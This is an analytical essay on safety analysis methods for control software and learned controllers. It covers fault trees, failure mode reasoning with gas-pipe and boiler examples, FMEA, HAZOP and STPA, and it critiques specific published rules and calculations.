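NASA's other case is the shutdown software of a Canadian nuclear power plant, about 6,000 lines of Pascal and Fortran. The fault tree analysis took three work-months and found no errors, but it led the engineers to add run-time checks. Full functional verification of the same software took 30 work-years, or 120 times as much work. The plant was probably Darlington in Ontario, whose shutdown systems were the first in Canadian nuclear power to rely on software. *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) describes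 how analysts there wrote tables relating the outputs of every subprogram to its inputs, and a separate team compared the tables with a mathematical description of the required behaviour. That work covered everything the program did, while the fault trees covered only a few hazards, so the factor of 120 does not compare two ways of doing the same job.

The regulator accepted the Darlington software but at first allowed no changes, because the safety of a change would have been hard to judge without repeating the entire verification. Retraining a neural network can change every weight at once, so a plant that relied on this kind of analysis for a network would face the same problem after each retraining.

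Yoon and colleagues tested backward analysis on programs with known faults, taken from an earlier experiment in which independent programmers wrote 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program. One condition in the program must be true if the angle formed by three successive radar points differs enough from 180 degrees. When the third point lies back in the direction of the first, the three points are still on one line, but the angle is zero. All four versions that Yoon and colleagues analysed got some form of this case wrong, a shared mistake of the kind that using different suppliers is supposed to prevent.

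Yoon and colleagues worked backwards from "the condition is false" and found 13 of the 18 pairs of faults known to make two of these versions fail together. They missed the other five, which involved rounding errors, because the analysis treated all arithmetic as exact. They had also removed the loops from the programs and chosen versions with relatively few rounding faults, so the 13 out of 18 was achieved under favourable conditions. They did the analysis by hand and acknowledge that it may be labour-intensive.

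Tools reduce the labour. *Safety verification of Ada programs using software fault trees* (Leveson, Cha and Shimeall, 1991) extended the templates to programs with exceptions and several tasks running at once, and students at the US Naval Postgraduate School built software that fills in the templates automatically. *Software Fault Tree Analysis of an Automated Control System Device* (Winter, 1995) applied this software to 74,000 lines of code controlling part of a missile test arena, which took less than 100 hours. That is more than 740 lines an hour, against perhaps a dozen in the Canadian case, though nobody reasoned through all 74,000 lines. Winter first selected the procedures that mattered for each hazard, then pruned the generated trees.

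NASA admits that different analysts may get different results from software fault tree analysis, because each decides which hazards to analyse and when to stop. Yoon and colleagues add that an analyst drawing a fault tree can declare an event infeasible without proof. The weakest precondition rules don't allow that shortcut, but analysts must still identify the hazards themselves.

### Building trees from component models

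Tracing code by hand is slow, and so is drawing the fault tree for the surrounding hardware. Kabir's *An overview of Fault Tree Analysis and its application* describes two decades of research on deriving the trees from system models instead. The best-known method is HiP-HOPS (Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies). Engineers describe how the components are connected and list what makes each component's output deviate. For a pressure sensor, the entry might be "output too low if the sensor has drifted or the supply voltage is too low". Starting from a deviation at the system's output, the tool follows the connections backwards and joins the local entries into one fault tree. If a designer moves a connection, the tool can rebuild the tree in moments, but people still have to write the local entries.

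Component fault trees work in a similar way. Each component has its own small tree, with ports through which failures enter from one neighbour and leave for the next. Höfig, Joanni and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based Reliability and Safety*, describe how such trees were used on two industrial systems, whose names they changed. A change to one component affected only that component's tree. A team that needed to know why an incoming signal might be wrong had to ask the team responsible for that signal, which might not have considered the failure before. But copying a component's tree for a redundant channel is dangerous unless someone looks for common causes of failure. Regulators may still want a conventional fault tree, and the one generated for the second system had the same logic as the hand-drawn tree but was harder to follow. These are engineers' impressions from two projects, without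 measurements of time saved or errors avoided.

ArChes generates component fault trees from controller diagrams made of function blocks. The type of each signal determines its possible failures. A true-or-false signal can be wrongly true or wrongly false, a number can be too high or too low, and any signal can be missing, unwanted, early or late. Rules for each type of block connect the failures of its output to those of its inputs. For example, if a block outputs true when a reading is at or below a limit, the output is wrongly true if the reading is too low.

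Zeller and colleagues say that their method needs no additional manual effort, but somebody has to write the rules. With six kinds of failure per signal, a library of a hundred block types needs about six hundred rules, and they are easy to get wrong. The published rule for an AND block makes its output wrongly false when an input is wrongly *true*, which is probably a slip. The rule for an OR block has a more serious weakness, because it makes the output wrongly false only if both inputs are wrongly false. This works for two sensors that measure the same pressure, but not for a valve that must close at high pressure or at high temperature. If only the pressure is high, the temperature signal is correctly false, so a wrongly false pressure signal is enough to keep the valve open. The generated tree would incorrectly show that two failures are needed.

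If a block type has no rules, ArChes assumes that any input failure can cause any output failure. This is cautious, but for a neural network treated as a single block, the only result would be that any faulty sensor might cause any wrong action. Jahanian and colleagues instead use failure mode reasoning to work out the program's failure behaviour from its blocks, and use HiP-HOPS for the hardware.

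### What the method needs

Backward analysis works in any programming language whose statements have an exactly defined meaning. A neural network meets this condition. Each neuron assigns a weighted sum to a variable, and a ReLU is an if statement:

```
if s > 0 then h := s else h := 0
```

A large network has too many paths for an analyst to check one by one. Each ReLU doubles the number of possible branch combinations, so the gas pipe network, with two ReLUs, has four combinations, and a network with 300 has about 2 × 10⁹⁰, although many of these are contradictory. Algorithms that compute preimages, the sets of inputs that lead to a given output, are designed to avoid listing every combination.

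The analyst must also state the hazard as a condition on the program's variables. For the gas pipe, that condition was "`close` is false", and the analyst only had to add how the readings relate to the true pressure. If a controller receives camera images, no variable corresponds to "a person is standing too close to the machine", and nobody can write that condition in terms of pixels. If a controller adjusts a valve every second, a tank may overflow after several hundred settings, none of them dangerous by itself, and the analyst would then have no single hazardous output to start from.

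## Failure mode reasoning: deriving failures from the program

The AND gate over the two sensors in the gas pipe's fault tree is correct for the comparing program. The averaging program needs an OR gate, because one sensor reading low can keep the valves open on its own. The sensors, wiring and valves are the same in both cases, so an analyst has to study the program to find the right gate.

Failure mode reasoning (FMR) automates this step. It starts from a failure at the program's output, such as a missing close command, and works backwards block by block to the sensor failures that can cause it. *A note on failure mode reasoning* (Jahanian, 2019) outlined the idea. Jahanian and McIver then worked out the mathematics, using the two gas pipe programs as their example. With the failure probabilities used earlier for the gas pipe, the two programs compare as follows.

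| Contribution to the PFD | Comparing program | Averaging program |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 0.000438 × 0.000438 = 0.0000002 | 0.000438 + 0.000438 = 0.00088 |
| Logic solver | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Both valves | 0.00017 | 0.00017 |
| Total | 0.00037 | 0.00125 |
| Band | SIL 3 | SIL 2 |

An analyst who missed the averaging block and drew the AND gate would understate the sensors' contribution by a factor of more than 4,500 and claim a safety integrity level that is one too high.

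The figure for the averaging program is somewhat pessimistic because it counts every low reading as enough to hide the hazard. With a limit of 98 bar, a sensor stuck at 60 bar hides pressures up to 136 bar, but one that has drifted 2 bar low hides only those between 98 and 99 bar. FMR deliberately makes the same simplification, tracking whether a value is too high or too low but not by how much.

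### Reported and intended values

Jahanian and McIver give every variable in the program two values. The reported value m is what the variable holds, and the intended value a is what it would hold if every sensor read correctly. If the two differ, the variable is in a failure state. For example, a sensor stuck at 60 bar while the pressure is 104 bar gives the pair (60, 104).

Each function block, or chain of blocks, computes some function f. The failure model applies f to both values:

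```
F(m, a) = (f(m), f(a))
```

If the second sensor is accurate, the averaging program produces these pairs:

```
                 reported   intended
Sensor 1            60         104
Sensor 2           104         104
Average             82         104
Close valve?      false       true
```

The last line is the dangerous failure: the program should command the valve to close and does not.

If every input is correct, m equals a, so f(m) equals f(a) and the output is correct. An output failure can therefore come only from an input failure. This holds because the intended output is defined as whatever the same program would compute from accurate readings, regardless of the specification. If a programmer enters the limit as 980 bar instead of 98, the intended command at 104 bar is "stay open", and the analysis shows no failure. Jahanian and colleagues state that they assume the program itself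 is correct. For a trained network, the same definition would count whatever the network had learned as correct.

### From values to failure modes

A pressure reading can be wrong in infinitely many ways, so Jahanian and McIver sort the pairs into a few failure modes, with each pair in exactly one.

| Kind of variable | Reported and intended value | Failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Number | m < a | too low |
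| Number | m = a | correct |
| Number | m > a | too high |
| True or false | reported false, intended true | wrongly false |
| True or false | both the same | correct |
| True or false | reported true, intended false | wrongly true |

"Correct" is not a failure, but the method needs it to describe cases in which only some of the inputs have failed.

A software fault tree for the averaging program ends in an exact condition on the readings, i1 + i2 ≤ 196. FMR ends in "sensor 1 reads too low or sensor 2 reads too low". The FMR result gives less information about the program, but an engineer can assign a failure rate to each event and use both events directly in a fault tree for the hardware.

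The next step is to describe each block in terms of modes alone. The abstraction of a block, written [f], takes the modes of the inputs and gives the set of modes that the output might have. It must satisfy one condition:

```
mode of F(m, a)  is a member of  [f](mode of (m, a)),   for every m and a
```

The predicted set has to contain the mode of the real result, whatever the actual numbers are. The set may have several members because the modes leave out the size of the errors. Suppose the true pressure is 90 bar, and one sensor reads too low and the other too high. Readings of 60 and 110 average 85, which is too low; 85 and 110 average 97.5, which is too high; and 80 and 100 average 90, which is correct. The complete table for the averaging block has nine cases.

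| | Sensor 2 too low | Sensor 2 correct | Sensor 2 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensor 1 too low** | too low | too low | any of the three |
| **Sensor 1 correct** | too low | correct | too high |
| **Sensor 1 too high** | any of the three | too high | too high |

The comparison block outputs "true" if its input is greater than a limit K. Its output is wrong only if the reported and intended values lie on opposite sides of K.

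| Position of the values | Output | Input |
|---|---|---|
| m ≤ K < a | wrongly false | too low |
| a ≤ K < m | wrongly true | too high |
| Both above K, or neither | correct | any of the three |

The resulting rule is the same for every K, so the tool can use it whether the limit is 98 bar or 980 bar.

These two blocks are easy to describe because raising an input never lowers the output. A block that takes the absolute value of its input is harder to describe. If the intended input is 8 and the reported input is 5, the input and output are both too low. If the intended input is −5 and the reported input is −8, the input is again too low, but the output is too high, at 8 instead of 5. The rule for this block therefore has to allow for an output that is either too high or too low, unless the analyst knows the sign of the input.

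### Working backwards

To go from an output failure to its causes, Jahanian and McIver define a backward transformer. For a set E of output modes, it collects every input mode that could lead to at least one of them:

```
back_f(E) = all input modes e for which [f](e) has a member in E
```

For "average too low", the analyst picks out the cells in the nine-case table that allow a low output. These are the five cells in which at least one sensor reads too low, so the average can be too low if sensor 1 or sensor 2 reads too low.

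This transformer asks for less than a weakest precondition, which contains only starting points that make the outcome certain. A low reading does not make a wrongly false command certain, since a reading of 150 bar for a true pressure of 160 is too low but still over the limit. In terms of modes, the weakest precondition for "wrongly false" would be empty, and the analyst would learn nothing. The backward transformer returns "too low" because some low readings do cause the failure. Jahanian and McIver write this as a failure triple:

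```
{input too low}  comparison block  {output wrongly false}
```

The triple means that at least one case of the first condition leads to the second. Programmers use similar triples to prove programs correct, but those must hold for every case.

For a chain of blocks, the tool applies the transformers one after another, starting at the output. In the averaging program, w is the average and o is the close command:

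```
o wrongly false
   <-  w too low                          (comparison block)
   <-  i1 too low  OR  i2 too low         (averaging block)
```

In the comparing program, v and z are the results of the two separate comparisons:

```
o wrongly false
   <-  v wrongly false  AND  z wrongly false    (OR block)
   <-  i1 too low  AND  i2 too low              (comparison blocks)
```

The last lines contain the two gates that an analyst would otherwise choose by judgement. On a larger program, the tool then simplifies the result to the smallest combinations of input failures and calculates their probabilities. These combinations play the same role as minimal cut sets.

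### Causes that are not real

Jahanian and McIver prove that the backward transformer is sound and complete. Sound means that every input mode it returns can produce the output failure, and complete means that it returns every input mode that can. (In program verification, "sound" often means nearly the opposite, that an analysis misses nothing.) Completeness matters more to a safety engineer, because a missing cause leaves a hazard out of the fault tree, while a false cause wastes effort. They check each block against its table of cases, then show that chaining blocks preserves both properties.

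Both properties are relative to the abstraction, however, and a chain of abstractions can be coarser than the program. Suppose one part of a program adds two flow readings, and another part later subtracts the second reading again:

```
x = i1 + i2
y = x - i2
```

The result y always equals i1, so an error in i2 cannot affect it. Under the published rules, however, the difference y can be too low if x is too low or i2 is too high, and x can be too low if i1 or i2 is too low. Working backwards therefore gives three causes, "i1 too low", "i2 too low" and "i2 too high", of which only the first is real. Each rule is correct for its own block, but the modes do not record that the same error in i2 enters twice and cancels out.

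Jahanian and McIver state a lemma that the chained abstraction equals the abstraction of the whole program, and they sketch its proof. The flow example shows that the lemma is too strong if the abstraction of the whole program means the most precise one. The chained abstraction can contain extra failure modes, though it never omits a real one. This error is conservative, but it inflates the PFD and may send engineers looking for a weakness that does not exist. It can arise wherever a signal reaches the output by more than one route.

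### The rule for an OR block

The practical version of the method also uses a shortcut that can err in the dangerous direction. In the full table for an OR block, the output is wrongly false when both inputs are wrongly false, or when one is wrongly false and the other is correctly false.

The second way is impossible on the gas pipe because both sensors measure the same pressure. If that pressure is over the limit, an accurate second sensor makes its comparison true and the valve closes. But the modes don't record what the sensors measure. With the full rule, the tool would report that one low sensor is enough to keep the valve open, and the comparing program would look no better than the averaging program. Jahanian and McIver therefore drop the uncertain cases in practice and keep only "both inputs wrongly false". They acknowledge that this may make the analysis incomplete in some cases,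 but justify it because it prevents combinations of healthy inputs from appearing as failures.

The shortcut fails in the same case as the OR rule that Zeller and colleagues use in ArChes, when the block joins two different hazards such as high pressure and high temperature. With one sensor for each hazard, a pressure sensor that reads low can keep the valve open by itself, with probability 0.000438. The shortcut requires both sensors to fail and gives 0.0000002, about 2,300 times too low. Jahanian and McIver also shorten the rule for AND blocks, which creates a matching problem. This matters in plants where a false signal shuts the process down, because an AND block then combines the hazards.

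An analyst can avoid the error by starting the trace at the pressure comparison, before the program merges the two hazards, and then analysing the temperature separately. To do this, the analyst must know where the program merges them, although Jahanian and colleagues say the analyst need not know what the program contains. The rule for the OR block in effect assumes that the two sensors back each other up, an assumption Jahanian and McIver criticize in hand-drawn fault trees.

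More exact tools could handle both this problem and the cancelling flow readings. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions, or proves that none exist. An engineer could specify that both gas pipe sensors should show the same pressure, that this pressure is over 98 bar, that the second sensor is accurate, and that the comparing program leaves the valve open. The solver would prove that no values satisfy these conditions, so one sensor reading low is not enough to leave the valve open. With separate pressure and temperature sensors, it would find a solution immediately. Jahanian and McIver consider such solvers a possible subject for further research. In their experiments, the solver's answers still had to be converted from particular values into failure modes.

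### The boiler

Jahanian and colleagues applied FMR to the protection system of a gas-fired boiler, whose steam drum must not run short of water. Three sensors, L1 to L3, measure the drum's water level, and two more, P1 and P2, measure its pressure. The pressure can range from 1 to 100 bar, which changes the density of the water and distorts the level measurement, so the program corrects the three level readings for pressure. It uses P1 for this correction and switches to P2 only if the diagnostics find a fault in P1. The program then compares each corrected reading with a limit and shuts off the gas if at least two of the three channels show a low level or a detected sensor fault.

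This is one of the 34 safety functions in the program, which has over 2,170 blocks, almost 100 wired inputs, 25 wired outputs and 250 signals exchanged with the operators' screens. Jahanian and colleagues loaded a copy of the program into their tool and specified one output and its undesired state. On this boiler a false output shuts off the gas, so a wrongly true output is the dangerous failure, and a wrongly false one causes a spurious trip.

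The tool found nine dangerous combinations, which fall into three groups. A sensor is "healthy" if the diagnostics detect no fault in it, but it can still give a wrong reading.

| Dangerous combination | Number | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Two level sensors read too high | 3 | 0.00000019 |
| P1 reads too high, two level sensors are healthy | 3 | 0.00044 |
| P1 has a detected fault, P2 reads too high, two level sensors are healthy | 3 | 0.0000000009 |

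The second group is the most useful result. The boiler has two pressure sensors, but the program ignores P2 as long as P1 appears healthy. If P1 drifts upwards without triggering the diagnostics, the program underestimates the water's density and calculates too high a level in all three channels, even if P2 and the three level sensors are working correctly. An analyst working from the equipment list might well miss this and put the two pressure sensors under an AND gate.

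The list has 30 combinations for spurious trips, and a hand count gives the same number. There are three pairs of level sensors, and each sensor in a pair may read too low or have a detected fault, which gives four combinations per pair and 12 in total. Another nine involve P1 reading too low, and the last nine involve P2 reading too low after a detected fault in P1.

Jahanian and colleagues compared the combinations with the description of the function and found what they expected. They also built a reference fault tree in a commercial program, which gave the same results. This is reasonable evidence that the tool worked correctly on this function, though the same team made both models, and the published lists cover only one of the 34 functions.

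Jahanian and McIver say the whole analysis of such a system takes under an hour if the failure data are available. They expect it to take days by hand and to need a fault tree of around 3,500 gates. They estimated the manual time rather than measuring it, but the division of labour makes a large time saving plausible. Jahanian and colleagues assume an average of 30 combinations of sensor failures per safety function, or about 1,020 for all 34 functions. The logic solver and the valves add only 34 combinations, because all the functions share them. The team modelled that hardware by hand in HiP-HOPS and in component fault trees, and imported the sensor combinations from FMR.

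### One sensor counted three times

HiP-HOPS gives a total PFD of 0.00188 for the boiler, and the component fault tree gives 0.0010. The totals differ because HiP-HOPS counts P1 three times, once for each pair of healthy level sensors. Jahanian and colleagues published the probabilities needed to calculate how much this adds.

| Part of the system | Adding all cut sets | Counting P1 once |
|---|---|---|
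| P1 reads too high | 3 × 0.00044 = 0.00131 | 0.00044 |
| Other sensor combinations | 0.0000006 | 0.0000006 |
| Logic solver | 0.00020 | 0.00020 |
| Output modules, relays and valves | 0.00037 | 0.00037 |
| Total | 0.00188 | 0.00101 |

The formula in the FMR tool, known as the Esary-Proschan approximation, has a remedy for repeated events, but it does not take effect here. It takes an event out and counts it once only if the event occurs in every cut set, whereas P1 reading too high occurs in three of nine. Applied to those three alone, the formula gives

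```
0.000438 × (1 - (1 - 0.998)³)  =  0.000438
```

where 0.998 is the chance that two particular level sensors are both healthy. This is the correct contribution, so grouping the cut sets before the calculation would have removed the error.

Jahanian and colleagues chose this approximation partly because it is more conservative than the exact formula. Overstating a PFD is safer than understating it, but they point out that a missed reliability target may force changes to the design. A company with a target of 0.0015 might buy equipment it doesn't need because the approximate PFD misses the target when the exact PFD meets it.

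P1 is still the largest single contributor in the corrected figures, with over 40% of the total. A pressure reading that is too high hides the hazard, so the program could use the lower of the two pressure readings instead. This would require changing one function block and no new hardware. Both sensors would then have to read too high to cause a dangerous failure, and the total would fall to about 0.00057, well inside the SIL 3 band, before any allowance for common causes. The drawback is that either sensor could cause a spurious trip by reading too low. At the failure rates in the study, this would add about one spurious trip every 2,300 years, while the boiler already has one about every 24 years, mostly because of its valves.

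### Timers, memory and unfamiliar blocks

FMR needs a rule for every type of block in the program. Jahanian and McIver publish rules for nine simple types, including addition, subtraction, comparison and the logical operations. A block that calculates water density from pressure needs its own rule, and someone has to work out whether increasing each input raises or lowers the result. A mistake in a rule would affect every program that uses the block. But engineers need to check each rule only once, whereas a hand-drawn fault tree needs a new check for every plant.

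The proofs do not cover programs that may run forever or that have no defined result for some inputs. Jahanian and McIver also leave loops and timing to future work. Timing is a significant gap because a protective program may have to wait before it acts. Suppose the gas valve closes only when the pressure reading has stayed over the limit for three seconds, so that brief disturbances do not stop production. If a loose wire makes the reading drop to zero for an instant every two seconds, the timer keeps restarting and the valve never closes. At most moments the command is wrongly false while the current input is correct, a case that the definitions rule out for a function of current readings.

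An analyst could restore the link between output failures and input failures by treating the last three seconds of readings as one input. But "too high" and "too low" would no longer be enough to describe that input, so the method would need further modes such as "interrupted" or "late". Blocks with memory cause the same difficulty. For example, a latch keeps a shutdown command active until an operator resets it, so its output can depend on readings from hours earlier.

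### Faulty parameters and other systems

Later work relaxes the assumption that the program is correct. Jahanian (2023), in *Failure mode reasoning in safety-critical programs*, a doctoral thesis at Macquarie University in Sydney, extends the method to incorrect parameters within the program. The gas pipe can illustrate the principle. If the limit K counts as another input of the comparison block, its rule becomes:

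```
o wrongly false  <-  i too low  OR  K too high
```

The programmer's entry of 980 instead of 98 is an example of "K too high". The tool has no record of what K should be, so it can only list K as a possible cause, and an engineer has to check its value against the specification. The list narrows the search in a program with thousands of connections. It would not reveal an averaging block used where the designers wanted two separate comparisons, because every parameter in that program may be correct.

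*From Function to Failure* (Jahanian, 2022) extends FMR from programs to models of whole systems. The same reasoning can apply to equipment if its normal function is known. For example, if a pump's flow rises with its speed, too low a flow can come from too low a speed. But a pump can also wear out, which breaks the rule that output failures come only from input failures, so the analyst has to add the pump's own faults as causes. A program's block diagram contains everything the method needs, whereas someone has to build a model of the pump first, and the analysis can be no more complete than that model.

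Jahanian wrote in 2025 that FMR had proved useful in his own engineering work, but that users need custom tools because ready-made ones are generally unavailable. Most of the evidence for the method comes from its inventor and his co-authors. The team on the boiler study included specialists in HiP-HOPS and component fault trees, but they used the sensor combinations from FMR as input to their own tools. A stricter test would have an outside team analyse the same program and compare its list of causes with the one from FMR. The test would preferably use a function that combines several hazards, where the shortened OR and AND rules are most likely to miss a cause.

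## Listing the ways a learned controller can fail

Fault trees and failure mode reasoning both start from a failure the analyst has already named, such as "no close command". With a learned controller, somebody first has to decide which failures belong on the list. Suppose a neural network sets the boiler's feedwater valve, which lets water into the steam drum. Once a second, the network receives the water level and pressure in the drum, the flow of steam out and the flow of water in, and sends the valve a new position between 0% (shut) and 100% (fully open).

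This output can go wrong in only five ways: the position can be too high or too low, arrive late or not at all, or stay stuck at an old value. An engineer can list these failures before training begins, and they would be the same if a function block program or an operator turning a handwheel set the position.

The conditions that make the network send a wrong position are much harder to list. If each reading can take 100 distinguishable values, the four readings have 100 million combinations. If the network also uses the readings from the previous nine seconds, there are 10⁸⁰ combinations. The network's output may be wrong in many separate regions of this space. One region might be where the water level is between 61 and 64%, the pressure is falling by more than 0.3 bar a second and the steam flow is above 80%, a combination engineers have no word for. In a function block program, somebody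 chose the boundaries, such as a limit of 98 bar, and could explain why.

A few regions do have names, such as the one boiler engineers call swell. When a factory suddenly draws more steam, the pressure in the drum drops and the bubbles in the water expand, so the level reading rises although the boiler is losing water. A network trained only on slow changes in demand may have learned to close the feedwater valve whenever the level is high, so during swell it would cut the water supply when the boiler needs more.

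Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, makes a similar distinction with terms from ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles that are unsafe without any fault in their equipment. An "insufficiency" is a weakness in the trained model, and a "triggering condition" is an input that exposes it. The network's ignorance of swell is an insufficiency, and a sudden demand for steam is the triggering condition. Burton considers it infeasible to specify the correct output for every input in all but the most trivial applications. Engineers can instead write a contract that limits what the model may do:

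```
for every input i:   if A(i) then G(i, M(i))
```

Here M(i) is the model's output, A is what the engineers assume about the plant, and G is the guarantee. For the feedwater network, A might be that all four sensors are accurate, and G that the valve never moves towards shut while steam flow exceeds water flow by more than 20%. Although G takes only one line to write, a list of the inputs that violate it could fill a book, and no analyst can produce that list by thinking about the word "valve".

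### Failure mode and effects analysis

An FMEA is a table that a team of experts fills in while the system is still in design. *FBS Model-based Maintenance Record Accumulation for Failure-Cause Inference in Manufacturing Systems* (2025) notes that industry standards, such as IEC 60812, prescribe both the format of the table and the procedure. The same paper observes that FMEA aims for broad coverage rather than long chains of causes. A row for the feedwater network could look like this:

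| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | How staff would notice | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve position too low | No sudden rise in steam demand during training | Drum runs short of water | Water flow stays below steam flow | Train on sudden rises; shut off the gas at low water level |

The first column comes directly from the short list of output failures. The second column includes sudden demand only because boiler engineers already know about swell. The unnamed region between 61 and 64% would belong in the same row, but nobody on the team would think of it.

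Many teams also rate how severe each failure is, how often it occurs and how easily someone would detect it, and combine the three ratings into a priority number. The frequency rating is hard to assign for a learned controller. A team can use maintenance records to estimate how often valves stick, but the network's failure rate depends on how often the plant enters a region that the team has not identified.

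Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose an FMEA for AI. They sort failures into four levels: technical components, the operating loop, the behavior of an AI agent, and networks of agents with their governance. Their summary table lists the causes, warning signs and controls for twelve failure modes, from poor calibration to collusion between agents. One of these failure modes carries over to the boiler fairly easily.

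| Column | Entry in the AI-FMEA | Equivalent for the feedwater network |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Distribution or concept drift | The boiler no longer behaves like the training simulator |
| Level | Technical component | Technical component |
| Typical causes | New users, sensors, policies or document collections | Scale on the tubes, a new type of level sensor |
| Detection signals | Drift in internal representations, errors on fixed test cases | Errors on a fixed set of recorded situations |
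| Controls | Drift monitoring, targeted re-evaluation, conservative routing | Hand control back to the old controller when conditions change |

This row could help a process engineer who has never trained a network. But drift is a condition that doesn't always lead to a wrong output, since the boiler could drift for a year while the network keeps the water at the right level. Another of the twelve rows, "unsafe actions", describes outputs. The table therefore mixes wrong outputs with conditions that may produce them, and it has no column for effects, which an FMEA normally includes. An engineer who uses it as a checklist still has to work out which wrong valve position each condition could cause, and what that would do to the boiler.

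### HAZOP guide words

HAZOP makes the output failures easy to list. When the team applies the guide words "no", "more", "less" and "late" to the valve position, it gets four of the five failures. Finding their causes inside the network or in its training is harder.

Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, tackle this with a method called HILLS. They applied it to an underwater vehicle that has to find a dock and park in it, using a neural network to recognize objects in camera images. The team examines the vehicle as a whole, then the development of the network, and finally the network's internal structure. These are typical rows from the three stages:

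| What the team examines | Deviation | Consequence | Cause | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle: data from camera to network | No action | Erratic trajectory | Camera briefly sends no data | Acoustic guidance as well |
| Development: labelling of images | Wrong label | Low prediction accuracy | Person makes a labelling mistake | Check the labels |
| Network: extraction of image features | Wrong extraction | "Dying ReLU" | Learning rate too large | Choose a suitable rate |

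The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the weights. If the changes are too large, a neuron's sum can become negative for every input. Its ReLU then always outputs zero, and training stops changing its weights.

Some of the old guide words needed new meanings. In a chemical plant, "less" might mean too little water, but here it means too little data during development. Qi and colleagues also added "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (for data that nobody can label) and "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered). For the boiler, combining "less" with "training runs with sudden changes in demand" would give a useful row: the network closes the valve during swell because it was trained in a simulator where demand changed only slowly, so the developers should add faster changes.

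The first row of the table is ordinary HAZOP and works as well for a network as for any other component. The second points to mistakes in development that an analysis of the finished vehicle might miss. The third is much weaker, because HAZOP looks for departures from what the designers intended, and nobody intended a particular value for a neuron that recognizes part of a dock. "Wrong extraction" also doesn't identify the water conditions, lighting or viewing angles under which the vehicle will fail to detect the dock.

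Qi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing guide words is quite subjective, and that experts may use different words for the same cause. This affects their method for tracing causes between the three stages, because the method links rows that share a guide word. They also sketch a network of probabilities to connect the rows, but its numbers are only illustrative.

### System-theoretic process analysis

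Leveson, who worked on software fault trees in the 1980s, began developing system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) in 2004. It treats safety as a control problem. Thomas (2020) describes its four steps in *STPA Introduction*. Analysts first define the losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what sends commands to each process and receives feedback from it. Third, they look for unsafe control actions, and fourth, they work out how each could occur.

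A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

1. The controller does not give a command that the situation requires.
2. It gives a command that causes a hazard in that situation.
3. It gives a suitable command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. It continues a command for too long or stops it too soon.

Analysts write each unsafe control action as a statement with four parts, namely the controller, the type, the command and the context. For the feedwater network, one entry would be:

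| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Controller | Feedwater network |
| Type | Gives a command that causes a hazard |
| Command | Move the valve towards shut |
| Context | Steam demand has just jumped, and bubbles have raised the water level |
| How it could happen | The level sensor is accurate, but demand changed only slowly in training |
| Requirement | Do not reduce the water supply while steam flow greatly exceeds water flow |

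The failure in this entry can occur without a broken part. The sensor reports the level correctly, the valve moves as commanded, and the computer runs the network without error.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a survey led by the HILLS study's lead author, reviews how researchers use STPA for systems with learned components. It follows the method's handbook in treating the four types as complete. That is plausible, since it is hard to see how a command could go wrong except by being missing, being given when it shouldn't be, coming at the wrong time or lasting the wrong length of time. The checklist that Hong and colleagues used has six types because it separates wrong order from bad timing and stopping too soon from lasting too long. The analysis of a run-time assured neural network controller (2022) used four again. But these lists cover only the type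 of command. The analyst still has to supply the context, which could be any unnamed region of the input space.

Of the 31 papers in the survey, only two model the development of the learned component as well as its operation. Qi and colleagues try to fill this gap with DeepSTPA, an extension of STPA, and apply it to a car's emergency braking controller trained by reinforcement learning. In one unsafe control action, the controller does not give the correct signal. Possible causes include an incomplete formula for scoring results and an image-processing layer that moves across the image in steps too large to pick up enough detail.

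The entries for the brake lead to general advice, such as adding more varied training examples or giving more informative rewards. None of the entries describes a road situation in which the brake would fail. Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as identifying hazards "comprehensively" and ordinary STPA as identifying them only "partially", but they don't report how many hazards either method found. They also say that a fuller list of causes would require experts in reinforcement learning.

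*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) introduces a more formal procedure for the last step of STPA, the search for causes. The procedure is meant partly to help new practitioners, who can get stuck at this step, and partly to give reviewers a way to find gaps.

### Is a wrong output enough?

Researchers disagree about whether these methods need a special version for learned components. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) studied how machine learning affects the car industry's functional safety standard. They agree that training introduces its own kinds of fault, such as an unsuitable network structure or a poor training set. But they argue that such a fault can only raise the finished component's error rate, and that the resulting failure is always an incorrect output for some input. Most software failures also take this form, so they conclude that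 the standard's existing recommendations for failure analysis apply unchanged.

Proponents of STPA disagree that something must fail for an accident to happen. Leveson writes in the *STPA Handbook* that accidents can also result from unsafe interactions between components, "none of which may have failed". Thomas (2018) gives the example of a Lufthansa Airbus that crashed in Warsaw in 1993, although its software did exactly what its designers had specified. The software checked for two signs that the aircraft was on the ground: a load of at least 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut, and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The aircraft touched down on one side first because of a crosswind, and its wheels slid over the wet runway. The wheel brakes did not work for 4 seconds and the reverse thrusters for 9, by which time the aircraft had used more than half of the runway. Two people died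 and 51 were seriously injured.

A second example is the Mars Polar Lander. According to Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Beginner Introduction*, the probe extended its legs 40 metres above the surface, which made the touchdown sensors send a brief signal. The software responded as required and shut down the engines, and the probe fell to the ground. *Software System Safety* (Leveson, 2004) gives an example from the process industry, in which a computer-controlled chemical reactor had an accident without any component failing.

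*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to AI, which might operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant finds an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and the technician follows it, although no single component appears to have failed.

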